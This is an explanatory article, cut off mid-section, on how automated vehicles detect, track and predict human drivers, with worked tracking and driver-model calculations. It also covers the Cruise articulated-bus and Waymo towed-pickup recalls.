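# Human awareness in automated vehicles: how they detect, model and adapt to human drivers, and what counts as an awareness violation

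## What it means for a car to be aware of human drivers

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions. These vehicles share the road with human drivers in what is called mixed traffic. Human awareness is the degree to which an automated vehicle detects those drivers, models what they will do and adapts to them. The term comes from robotics research and does not mean the vehicle is conscious.

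Mixed traffic is already common in some places. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

### A merge, step by step

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling along a motorway at 80 km/h and a human driver comes down the slip road level with it at the same speed. If 200 metres of the merging lane remain, the human driver, covering about 22 metres a second, has about nine seconds to merge ahead of the automated vehicle or behind it.

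If the automated vehicle slows by two metres a second and the human driver holds speed, then after five seconds the human driver is ten metres ahead, roughly two car lengths, and can start to move over. But if the human driver also slows by two metres a second, meaning to drop in behind, the cars are still level after five seconds and have used up about a hundred metres of lane. The best move for each depends on what the other does.

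The software handles this in three steps: sensing, prediction and planning. In sensing, the vehicle detects the car on the slip road and tracks its position and speed. In prediction, a driver model, which is a rule or learned function, predicts what the human driver will do next. In planning, the software uses that prediction to choose a manoeuvre.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a newer class of driving software, the interaction-aware controller, which predicts how human drivers would respond to the vehicle's own manoeuvres. It feeds those predictions into a cost function, a formula that puts numbers on aims such as safety and comfort, and selects the driving policy that scores best. If *a* is a manoeuvre open to the vehicle and *h(a)* is the driver's predicted response, the controller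 looks for the *a* that minimises the cost *C(a, h(a))*. A simpler planner forecasts one path *h* for the other car and minimises *C(a, h)*, so it cannot represent the possibility that slowing down will encourage the other driver to go first.

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, divides the chain slightly differently, into perception, prediction, evaluation and control, and argues that a vehicle that responds to people's reasons needs some way to identify the relevant human agents. In the merge, a dozen cars may be within sensor range, but the two that probably matter are the one on the slip road and the one close behind, whose driver will have to brake if the automated vehicle slows. If the software misses a driver or wrongly treats one as irrelevant, the planner cannot allow for that driver's response.

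Robotaxis now meet this situation less often. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to intervene.

### From shared documents to rescue robots

The word "awareness" came to robotics from the study of software for people who work together. Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, defined it as "an understanding of the activities of others", which gives a person a context for their own activity. They criticised collaborative writing systems that made people report on their work through notes and messages, or that fixed each person's role in advance. People who write such reports do the work for others' benefit, and cannot know what a colleague will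 need or when.

Their alternative was to let people see one another's work as it happened. Groups of three designers, linked by audio or video, spent 90 minutes planning an unstaffed post office in a text editor that showed everyone's typing on every screen. They moved in and out of joint work without formally announcing it, because the shared document and their talk kept each of them up to date. Drivers also learn much of what they know about each other passively, by watching how the other car moves.

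Gutwin and Greenberg later defined the idea more precisely for small groups in a shared workspace, as knowledge of where others are working, what they are doing and what they are going to do next. A driver wants to know nearly the same things about a car on the slip road, but these studies covered only awareness between people.

Drury, Scholtz and Yanco (2003), in *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions*, made the move to machines, with data from an urban search and rescue competition. They set out their reasoning again in a short follow-up, *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*. A group may contain any number of people and any number of robots, they point out, and people bring a degree of free will and cognitive ability that robots do not. A definition built for equals would not fit. They therefore split awareness into five kinds:

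- **Human-robot:** what the people understand about the robots' locations, identities, activities, status and surroundings, and how certain they are of it.
- **Human-human:** what the people understand about one another's locations, identities and activities.
- **Robot-human:** what the robots know of the people's commands, and of any constraints that may oblige them to change course or not comply with a command.
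- **Robot-robot:** what the robots know of other robots' commands and plans, and of the coordination needed to share out tasks afresh.
- **Overall mission awareness:** what the people understand about the joint goal and the progress towards it.

The human-robot and robot-human entries are unequal. The person should understand a good deal about the robot, including its battery level and the state of its sensors, while the robot needs to know only its orders and its limits. It isn't required to know where the person is, what they are attending to or what they will do next.

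All the cases Drury and colleagues had analysed by the time of the follow-up involved a single operator, and few of the robots had much autonomy. Every awareness problem they found was of the human-robot kind, in which an operator lost track of the robot's position, state or surroundings. They defined the robot's awareness of people, which is the part that matters for automated driving, but observed no failures of it.

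### Three skills for the robot

Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues soon developed that part further in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2006). They wanted a toolkit of measures that different laboratories could share, and they proposed scoring robots on how aware they are of humans. The passage appears word for word in a 2004 draft with the same title by Fong, Kaber and colleagues. Both texts divide human awareness into three skills, which an evaluator can assess separately or together.

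The most basic skill is human-oriented perception, which means detecting and tracking people and recognising gestures and speech. User modelling and monitoring goes further and covers what the person is thinking, attending to and doing. User sensitivity includes adapting the robot's behaviour to the person, measuring their feedback and recognising their state.

This requires far more of a machine than the 2003 definition did. Steinfeld and colleagues cite that definition and keep its reference to commands, but they add "expectations, constraints, intent" in brackets. The addition makes a large difference because a robot may have to infer the intent of a person who has told it nothing, whereas it receives commands directly. They also use Scholtz's list of five roles that a person can have in relation to a robot (supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander), each of which requires different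 information and awareness.

### Carrying the idea over to driving

Scarì and colleagues at Delft University of Technology applied the concept to driving in 2025. They objected that developers of interaction-aware controllers mostly test them on quantities such as speed, acceleration, safety margins and computing time, often in simulations without human drivers. They assembled measures from human-robot interaction research into a framework with four domains, ranging roughly from the human driver's experience to the vehicle's capacities.

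| Domain | What it covers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | The human driver's experience, including prior expectations | Trust in technology, psychological safety, physical safety, spatial comfort |
| Interaction perception | How the human driver reads the vehicle's behaviour | Legibility, sociability, subjective ratings |
| Interaction effort | The mental and physical work the encounter costs the human driver | Situation awareness, workload, smoothness |
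| Interaction ability | The vehicle's capacity to perceive, adapt and respond | Movement similarity, quantitative performance, human awareness, autonomy, self-awareness |

(Legibility is how easily and confidently people can infer a vehicle's next move and goal from its behaviour. Sociability is its conformity to social conventions, such as letting others merge.)

Human awareness belongs to the domain of interaction ability and has four components. Three are the skills from 2004 and 2006 applied to driving: detecting and tracking human drivers and their vehicles, modelling and monitoring their behaviour, and adapting to it. The fourth is the awareness violation, a failure to show the awareness or give the response that human drivers expect, which leads them to misread the vehicle. The framework's own simulator study of merging did not measure human awareness separately, but used collisions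 and merging order as measures of the whole domain.

The wording changed little when it was carried over from robots to cars, and the component is still called "user modelling". But the driver on the slip road is not a user of the automated vehicle. The closest of Scholtz's five roles is the bystander, so several parts of the 2003 scheme do not fit this driver well.

Drury and colleagues described a robot that knows a person's instructions and the constraints on its work. Another driver gives an automated vehicle no instructions, so on a literal reading the vehicle would have almost nothing to be aware of. The part of the definition that still applies is the 2006 explanation in brackets, which lists the other person's expectations, constraints and intent. The software has to infer these from a moving car. A turn signal helps, but it shows only that the driver wants to move over, not whether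 they mean to go ahead of the automated vehicle or behind it.

The 2003 definitions also concern people and robots working together, whereas an automated car and a human driver at a merge have no joint task. They have separate destinations and, for a few seconds, want the same stretch of road. Both want to avoid a collision, but either might prefer that the other give way. A driver may therefore have a reason to hide their intentions, while a rescue robot's operator has every reason to give clear instructions.

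A vehicle also has very little time to get to know a driver. Scarì and colleagues hope that vehicles can observe individual drivers and tailor their responses to them. An operator may work with the same robot for hours, but in the merge above the vehicle has nine seconds, some of which will pass before the other driver does anything revealing. The software must therefore base most of its predictions on how drivers behave in general, with a small correction for this one.

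### Awareness and autonomy

Scarì and colleagues write that the amount of human awareness a vehicle needs is "directly proportional" to its level of autonomy. They cite papers from 2003 and 2006, but the claims in those papers are more cautious. Steinfeld and colleagues wrote that the level of awareness depends on how much autonomy designers expect of the robot and on the roles that people play. In their follow-up, Drury and colleagues wrote only that robots at different levels of autonomy need greater or lesser amounts of awareness, without saying whether more autonomy requires more awareness or less.

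Taken literally, direct proportion means that doubling the autonomy doubles the awareness required, so both need a unit. Autonomy could be measured by neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can leave a robot unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Human awareness has no such unit. An evaluator can grade detection, modelling and adaptation, but none of these papers gives a way to combine the grades into one quantity.

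The phrase may mean only that more autonomy calls for more awareness. That is more plausible, and it is mostly right for bystanders, because the software has to watch for people in the robot's path when no remote operator can do so. But a more autonomous robot needs fewer commands. A remotely steered robot needs an instruction for every movement, whereas one that plans its own route may need little more than a destination. Under the 2003 understanding of what a robot should know about people, the awareness requirement could therefore well shrink as autonomy grows.

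The direction of the relation therefore depends on the person's role, a condition missing from the 2025 sentence. Circumstances also matter, since the same vehicle at the same level of autonomy needs far more awareness beside a busy slip road than on an empty motorway at night.

### Other kinds of awareness around the same car

Situation awareness is the term most likely to be confused with a car's awareness of human drivers, because the two have such a similar structure, but situation awareness is something the human has. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do next, and Scarì and colleagues adopt her definition. In one standard test, researchers pause an experiment at a random moment and ask the participant what was going on.

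In the merge, the human driver can have situation awareness without the vehicle having human awareness, and vice versa. The software may detect the driver, predict a merge in front and slow down to allow it, while the driver never notices the gap. Or the driver may follow the automated vehicle's every movement while its software fails to detect the driver's car. A study that measures only the driver's situation awareness therefore cannot show how well the vehicle detected, predicted or adapted.

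Self-awareness, in the engineering sense, is how accurately a robot assesses its own state, capabilities and limits. Steinfeld and colleagues list it separately from human awareness, as does the Delft framework. Steinfeld and colleagues assess a robot's knowledge of its built-in limitations, its monitoring of its own condition and its recovery from faults. Self-awareness and human awareness affect each other on the road. If a lorry blocks the sensors' view of a slip road and the software does not register this, the planner cannot distinguish an empty slip road from one with an unseen driver on it.

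The human driver can also be the person inside the car. Many vehicles on sale drive themselves only in part and rely on someone at the wheel to resume control, so a large literature deals with that person's attention. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), for example, concerns interfaces that support situation awareness when a driving system fails silently. Bazilinskyy (2026) counts merges among the situations that fall outside an automated lane-keeping system's operating conditions and trigger a take-over request, a prompt for the person to start driving again. When this happens on the motorway, that person has to watch the car on the slip road, and the encounter is again between two human drivers.

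## Detecting and tracking other drivers

An automated vehicle can respond to a particular human driver only if its software has detected that driver's car and tracked it over time. The software turns sensor data into a list of road users for the planner to work from, and updates it several times a second. Each entry usually holds an identity number, a class such as car or cyclist, position, size, heading, speed and some estimate of how uncertain these figures are.

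### From sensor data to a list

Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). Waymo (2026) has since announced the start of fully autonomous operations with this equipment. A camera records colour and texture, so it can show a lit brake light, but the software has to infer distance from the image. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives a car's shape and position. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It also uses the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when its source or reflector moves, to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding.

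Combining sensors helps because each has different weaknesses. Lidar points become sparser with distance and degrade in fog, rain and snow, while camera-based distance estimates become less accurate with range (Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues, 2026, *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions*). Radar keeps working in bad weather and at long range, but its points are sparse and noisy and describe shape poorly. In an example from Waymo (2021), the vehicle starts to slow for distant traffic using only camera and radar data, then refines its response as lidar adds detail.

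Detection and classification usually happen together. A neural network takes the sensor data for one instant and outputs a box around each object, with a class and a confidence score. *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector that combines cameras and lidar, scored 74.7 out of 100 for mean average precision on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. This score rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. For the objects it found, the average error was 25 centimetres in position, 0.22 metres a second in speed and about 17 degrees in heading.

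Those position and speed errors are small for a car, but the heading error is large compared with the angle of a lane change. A car that moves 3.5 metres sideways over five seconds at 80 km/h points, on average, less than two degrees away from the direction of its lane. The 17-degree heading error is an average over several classes of road user, and is probably lower for cars. Even so, sideways drift over several frames is likely to reveal a lane change sooner than the angle of the bounding box.

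Results also depend heavily on where the test takes place. Xu and colleagues ran the CenterPoint detector on recordings from lorries, where half the labelled objects were more than 75 metres away and 40% were moving faster than 20 metres a second. Its precision score was 33%, compared with 58% on the nuScenes dataset.

### One tracking update in numbers

A detector of this kind processes each instant separately, so tracking software links detections over time by matching new ones to cars already on its list. The software usually uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement, weighting each by its reliability.

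Suppose the last estimate put a car 50.0 metres past a bridge, moving at 22 metres a second, and new sensor data arrive a tenth of a second later. The filter assumes the car has kept its speed, so it predicts a position of 50.0 + 22 × 0.1 = 52.2 metres. Say the typical error (standard deviation) is 0.3 metres for that prediction and 0.4 metres for the detector.

The new data contain two detections, at 51.7 and 55.2 metres, and the software has to decide which one is the car. A common test is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between prediction and detection relative to the expected error. In one dimension, its square is the squared gap divided by the combined variance, here 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. This gives 0.5² / 0.25 = 1 for the detection at 51.7 metres and 3² / 0.25 = 36 for the one at 55.2 metres, so the software matches the car to the first. In dense traffic the values can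 be close, so some trackers also compare the cars' appearance.

The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction, called the gain, is the prediction's variance divided by the combined variance:

*K* = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

new position = 52.2 + 0.36 × (51.7 − 52.2) = 52.02 metres

The typical error falls to 0.24 metres, which is lower than for either source alone. The filter also updates its speed estimate, although the detector measured only position, because a car that is short of its predicted position has probably been going more slowly than estimated. If the filter's errors in position and speed have a covariance of 0.12, the gain for speed is 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48, and the speed estimate drops from 22 to 21.76 metres a second.

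Xu and colleagues add an update from radar. Suppose radar reads 21.0 metres a second with a typical error of 0.5, and the filter's speed error is still about 1. The gain is now about 0.79 and the estimate falls to roughly 21.2, a much larger correction than the position measurement produced. In their tests on the lorry recordings, this update and a better matching procedure together cut identity switches, in which the software confuses one vehicle with another, from 5,325 to 3,716. These switches matter for awareness because the software attaches a vehicle's history to the wrong driver. The improved tracker still missed about 35% of the labelled objects.

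Radar helps least in the merge described earlier because it measures speed only along the line between sensor and target. When a car on the slip road is level with the automated vehicle, the car's forward motion is perpendicular to that line. The automated vehicle then has to infer any braking from position measurements, which takes time. If the driver brakes at two metres a second squared, the car is only 25 centimetres behind the constant-speed prediction after half a second, less than the detector's error in the example. After a full second, the gap is a metre.

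### What the car shows about its driver

Brake lights come on before that gap opens, and software recognizes them fairly well. Chai, Mu and Xu (2024), in *TLD*, labelled 152,690 images, mostly from driving videos on YouTube, and trained networks to classify the lights of one car at a time. Their best network reached an F1 score of 96.8 out of 100 for brake lights and 86.8 for turn signals. F1 combines the share of real signals found with the share of reported signals that are correct. The network found about 82% of left and right signals but only 68% of hazard lights, where both sides flash.

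The network's overall accuracy of 98.6% on turn signals is less impressive than it sounds, because more than 95% of the cars in the test had no signal on. One of the other networks labelled every car "off" and still scored 95.1%. The published scores may also be too high because Chai and colleagues split their images at random between training and testing, so pictures of the same car could have landed in both sets.

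A blinking turn signal is dark about half the time, so a single image isn't enough to tell whether the signal is on. Chai and colleagues' software therefore treats a signal as on once it has been lit for 0.1 seconds, and as off only after 0.6 seconds of darkness. A light that blinks once a second is dark for about half a second at a time, so the software still treats it as on between blinks. Hazard lights look exactly like a turn signal when the lights on one side are out of sight.

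Range limits how early an automated vehicle can read another driver's taillights. *Taillight Detection for Driving Intention Recognition in Multiscene Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Wenjuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method stays highly accurate up to 30 metres and at relative speeds up to 25 km/h. At 80 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so a planner on a motorway needs to react to many drivers before it can rely on this method to read their lights.

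Results so far are not encouraging for developers who hope that vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, will read such cues more flexibly. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) included brake lights in a group of tasks about objects on the road, and the best model tested scored about 61% on that group. Judging intentions was a persistent weak point. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) compared more than 25 models on over 2,600 scenarios. The best scored 57%, compared with 65% for people under similar constraints. The models did well on static objects but poorly on vehicle dynamics.

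Models may sometimes contain the information but fail to use it. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the camera car's own movements from video. Their answers were unreliable, yet simple classifiers trained on their internal visual features recognised the motion well. Light additional training also recovered much of the performance, so the weakness may be easier to fix than one would expect from the raw scores.

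An automated vehicle can use another car's lane position even when its driver doesn't signal. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on vehicle positions and distances to predict whether a car would change lane to the left, change to the right or stay in its lane. Accuracy was 85.4% when the training and test data came from the same place, but fell to 71.9% when the network was trained on German motorways and tested on Hong Kong ones, or the reverse. Training on data from both raised it to 86.8%. The movements that precede a lane change appear to differ from place to place, so a vehicle that predicts lane changes well in one city may do worse in another.

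The driver's face and hands would in principle be more informative than the car's motion. The literature review in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) cites studies with cameras inside the car, which found that head movements can reveal a manoeuvre before the car's motion does. Little of this is visible from outside. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues showed people high-resolution photographs of an approaching car in nine lighting conditions, at distances from 5 to 30 metres. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers were that the viewer couldn't see where the driver was looking. When people did judge the driver's gaze, they chose correctly between two options only 60% of the time.

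That experiment tested human eyes. A vehicle's cameras might do better, but windscreen reflections affect them too. Hand signals are hard for software to read even without glass in the way. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, filmed an actor making traffic gestures one to two metres from the camera, against a white wall. Three models had F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for human experts. The study used only eight short clips and models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. However, its task was easier than reading a driver's wave through a windscreen.

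### What stays hidden

The software has to infer a driver's intentions from indirect evidence, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists as motion, context and traffic rules. It can't observe attention or impairment directly either. If a car on the slip road slows down, its driver may be giving way, reading a message or reacting to something ahead, but the software makes the same entry in its list of road users in all three cases. A drunk or exhausted driver may drift within the lane or brake late, but so may a sober, rested one.

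Signals don't remove the ambiguity, because drivers use them to mean different things. Chai and colleagues describe lorry drivers who switch on the left turn signal to warn the car behind that overtaking is unsafe, and the right one to show that the road is clear. Software that assumed the left signal meant a left turn would misread the driver.

Motion is the main evidence largely because it is always available. A driver can forget to signal, and glare can hide a face, but a car can't change lane without moving sideways. Several sensors can also measure movement, and at much longer range than lights can be detected. People seem to rely on motion in much the same way. AlAdawy and colleagues concluded that pedestrians use the car's movement to decide whether to cross, even though 79% of their participants had believed that they could make eye contact through a windscreen.

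### When a vehicle disappears from view

Occlusion, when one object blocks the sensors' view of another, is common. In the lorry recordings that Xu and colleagues used, 39% of the labelled objects were less than 41% visible. If a car passes behind a lorry, the tracker can keep the car's entry for a while by repeating the prediction step without measurements to correct it. When the car reappears, the software tries to match it to the old entry. If nothing matches for long enough, the software deletes the entry. Xu and colleagues also use radar to keep a car's entry when enough radar points with the right speed fall where the tracker predicted the car would be.

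Uncorrected predictions go wrong quickly. If the driver behind the lorry brakes at three metres a second squared, a constant-speed prediction puts the car six metres too far forward after two seconds. But if the software deletes the car's entry too early, the planner may treat an occupied stretch of road as empty. The software therefore has to keep tracking a hidden car while treating its estimate as uncertain. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi's software kept tracking a hidden object but assigned too little uncertainty to its estimate.

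### The Cruise vehicle and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then the robotaxi unit of General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus that had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections at first. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid the front section, and within a few seconds the bus began to slow. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward in traffic and that the rear would move with it.

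Cruise's public account, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, describes the mistake more explicitly. The car reacted to the predicted actions of the bus's front section, which it could no longer see, rather than to what the rear section was actually doing. It braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). Nobody was hurt. Cruise described the damage to its car as minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate.

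The system detected the rear section, which was in plain view, and its tracker sensibly retained the fact that the bus had a front section and could bend. The error was in prediction, where a guess about the hidden front section overrode a measurement of the visible rear section. It was as if the filter in the worked example had predicted 52.2 metres, received a measurement of 51.7 and left its estimate almost unchanged.

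Cruise traced the flaw to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It updated the whole fleet on 25 March, two days after the crash, and then filed a recall for 300 units with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Cruise said the update would significantly improve performance near articulated vehicles and that the collision would not recur, but neither document explains what changed in the code. It also said its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind.

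### The Waymo vehicles and the towed pickup

Nine months later, on 11 December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. The first Waymo vehicle came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo vehicle hit the pickup a few minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and neither Waymo vehicle had a passenger.

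In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The mismatch was not a sensor error. The pickup's rearmost axle was steered at a sharp angle, so the pickup never swung into line behind the tow truck. Waymo doesn't say which path the software predicted. Its emphasis on a towed vehicle "persistently not tracking behind" its tow truck suggests the software predicted that the pickup would straighten out and clear the lane, though it may instead have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was pointing.

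Waymo attributes the fault to prediction and does not mention a failure to detect the pickup in either of its accounts. Repeated observation should have helped, since each new measurement would have shown the pickup still in the lane at its odd angle. Waymo began sending out corrected software on 20 December 2023, finished on 12 January 2024 and filed a recall covering 444 units in February. Like Cruise, it did not describe what it changed in the software.

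### Why finding the car isn't enough

In both cases, the automated vehicle hit an object with no driver in it. The bus driver sat in the hidden front section, and the person moving the pickup sat in the tow truck. A list of road users describes moving objects, but human awareness also requires the software to work out who controls each object and what that person is doing. Cruise's software correctly linked the sections of the bus but misjudged what the driver was doing.

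An automated vehicle has to detect a car and track it for a moment before it can determine whether the driver is speeding up to go ahead or braking to merge behind. A cautious vehicle can sensibly slow beside a blind slip road without having detected anyone on it, but it is then responding only to the possibility of a driver.

Developers' detection and tracking scores do not measure any of this. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, an object counts as correctly found if its estimated centre is within two metres of its true centre. By that standard, the rear of the San Francisco bus could have counted as correctly found in every frame up to the collision.

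## Modelling what a driver will do

Cruise and Waymo both traced their collisions to wrong predictions about vehicles that their software had already detected. The tracking filter in the worked example predicts only a tenth of a second ahead, so assuming that a car keeps its speed does little harm. A planner has to predict several seconds ahead, during which people brake, change lane and react to one another. It therefore needs a driver model that links a driver's next moves to the situation around them.

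Most driver models belong to one of four families: rules for following the car in front, models of drivers who maximise a reward, cognitive models from psychology, and models learned from recorded traffic.

### Following the car in front

Treiber and colleagues published the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000, and it remains a standard tool of traffic research. It computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car in front, and the closing speed Δ*v*. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) gives the formula as follows, with *D* standing here for the gap the driver would like to have:

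acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*D*/*s*)²]

*D* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

The term *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴] describes driving on an empty road. The driver accelerates at nearly *a* from low speed and eases off near the desired speed *v*₀. The term (*D*/*s*)² describes braking, and it grows quickly once the actual gap *s* is smaller than the desired gap *D*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀ for standing traffic, the distance the car covers in a preferred time headway *T*, and an allowance for closing in on the leader. The constant *b* is the braking rate the driver finds comfortable.

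Suppose a driver is doing 20 metres a second, 40 metres behind a car doing 15. Their desired speed is 30 metres a second, their headway 1.5 seconds and their minimum gap 2 metres, with an acceleration of 1 and comfortable braking of 1.5 metres a second squared. Then

*D* = 2 + 30 + 100 / (2√1.5) = 2 + 30 + 40.8 = 72.8 metres

acceleration = 1 × [1 − 0.20 − (72.8/40)²] = 1 − 0.20 − 3.31 ≈ −2.5 metres a second squared

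The predicted braking is well above the comfortable level. The model exceeds that level whenever the gap becomes too small, which prevents simulated cars from colliding. The driver needs far less, since steady braking at about 0.3 metres a second squared would just avoid hitting the leader. If the leader were also travelling at 20 metres a second, the desired gap would shrink to 32 metres and the formula would give a slight acceleration of 0.16 metres a second squared.

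The constants describe a driver's habits. *Flow* (2017), a software framework for simulating mixed traffic, lists the same typical values except for a headway of one second. With that shorter headway, the predicted braking drops from 2.5 to about 1.7 metres per second squared. With a long enough record of a driver, software could therefore fit a headway to that person.

The model's main weakness is that it covers only one leader in one lane. A car on a slip road usually has no car in front of it, so the formula would predict acceleration towards the desired speed whatever the cars on the motorway did. Traffic simulators add separate rules for lane changes, such as MOBIL. Rahmani and colleagues accept that such rules capture the behaviour of traffic as a whole, but find that they reproduce the variety among individual drivers poorly. The formula also always returns the same acceleration for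 the same inputs, while real drivers' responses vary.

### Drivers who maximise a reward

Another family of models starts from what a driver wants. A reward function scores each possible action, and the model predicts that the driver will choose the sequence of actions with the highest total:

*R* = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature of the situation, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the weight θ expresses how much the driver cares about it. Researchers choose the features by hand and learn the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the weights that make recorded behaviour most probable. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. One function can then cover following, overtaking and merging, which the Intelligent Driver Model cannot do.

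Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, tested a reward model of human driving against real traffic. Designers of interaction-aware controllers often used reward models or the Intelligent Driver Model, but Siebinga and colleagues knew of no one who had validated either on natural driving for that use. They rebuilt the reward model from one of the earliest of these controllers, by Sadigh and colleagues. The model's four features were keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

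Siebinga and colleagues used drone footage of German motorways. They extracted 5,581 changes to the left-hand lane and tried to train a separate copy of the model on each one. For 2,302 of them the procedure found no usable weights, apparently because it kept moving toward weights that rewarded drivers for straying from their preferred speed. They then placed each of the remaining 3,279 copies in the situation it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go.

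Every human driver in these recordings had changed lane safely, but the model changed lane in only 40.2% of cases. In 26.7% it hit another vehicle, in 15.0% it left the road, and in 18.1% it stayed behind the car in front. When it did change lane, it left a smaller safety margin than people had. The average values correspond to a time to collision of about two seconds as it crossed the line, compared with about five seconds for the human drivers.

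Many of the collisions happened because of how the collision feature was defined. It was a fixed zone around each vehicle, and real drivers often moved into that zone when they changed lanes. The learning procedure could fit this behaviour only by giving the feature a low weight, as if the driver cared little about collisions. With that weight, the simulated driver still had no reason to enter the zone in the next lane, so it stayed in its lane and hit the slower car ahead.

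The result counts against this reward function, but it doesn't rule out the whole family. The simulated driver planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, in five steps of 0.04 seconds, which is too short to capture much of the benefit of overtaking a lorry further up the road. Siebinga and colleagues left longer horizons for later work, but they expected other models with distance-based collision features to fail in similar ways and suggested using features based on time to collision instead. Because they tested the model alone, they could not say how much harm its errors would do inside a controller. Wrongly predicting that a driver will stay in lane is plainly dangerous if the automated vehicle speeds up beside them, whereas a model that exaggerates how closely people cut in would tend to make the vehicle too cautious.

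Researchers have also relaxed the assumption that drivers always pick the best action. A noisy-rational model gives better actions a higher probability, without ruling out worse ones. A risk-aware model also accounts for how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) reports a user study that compared the two models in a driving task with a traffic light that might turn red. The risk-aware model predicted drivers' actions better, particularly when they chose badly. When the light turned red often, both models predicted what people did.

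Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, argues that people have neither the time nor the mental capacity to optimise continuously, so they look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until something goes wrong. A model based on this view has to describe how people reach a decision.

### Perception, evidence and hesitation

A driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic watches the approaching car and either goes or gives up on the gap. In evidence accumulation models, evidence for going or waiting builds up over time with some random noise, and the driver acts when the total reaches a boundary. Psychologists developed these models for simple laboratory choices. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply them to traffic.

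*Are you sure?* (2024) describes the version for left turns. The evidence *x* changes at an average rate of

α × (*g* − θ)

where *g* is the "generalized gap", a weighted sum of the oncoming car's time to arrival and its distance. θ is the critical gap at which the evidence favours neither option, and α sets how strongly the driver responds to what they see.

In an invented example, an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, so it will arrive in four seconds. If each metre counts for 0.05 and the critical value is 6, then *g* = 4 + 3 = 7 and the evidence drifts towards going. As the car approaches, *g* falls, dropping below 6 after about 0.6 seconds, when the car is 51 metres away. From then on the evidence drifts towards waiting. A driver who hasn't moved off by then will probably wait, though noise in the process means that some will still go. A prediction like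 this is more useful to an approaching automated vehicle than a single probability of turning, because it keeps changing while the other driver hesitates.

In one experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, the oncoming vehicle appeared at the instant the driver stopped at the line, so the researchers knew exactly when the driver began receiving evidence. Bontje and colleagues report that a model with a fixed boundary could match the drivers' choices. To match their response times as well, the model needed both changing evidence and a boundary that fell as the gap closed, which represents growing urgency. A later study with accelerating and decelerating vehicles found no benefit from a falling boundary, and overtaking studies have also given inconsistent results. *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) added the driver's initial speed to the model. Only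 versions in which faster drivers started closer to the decision to overtake reproduced all the response-time patterns.

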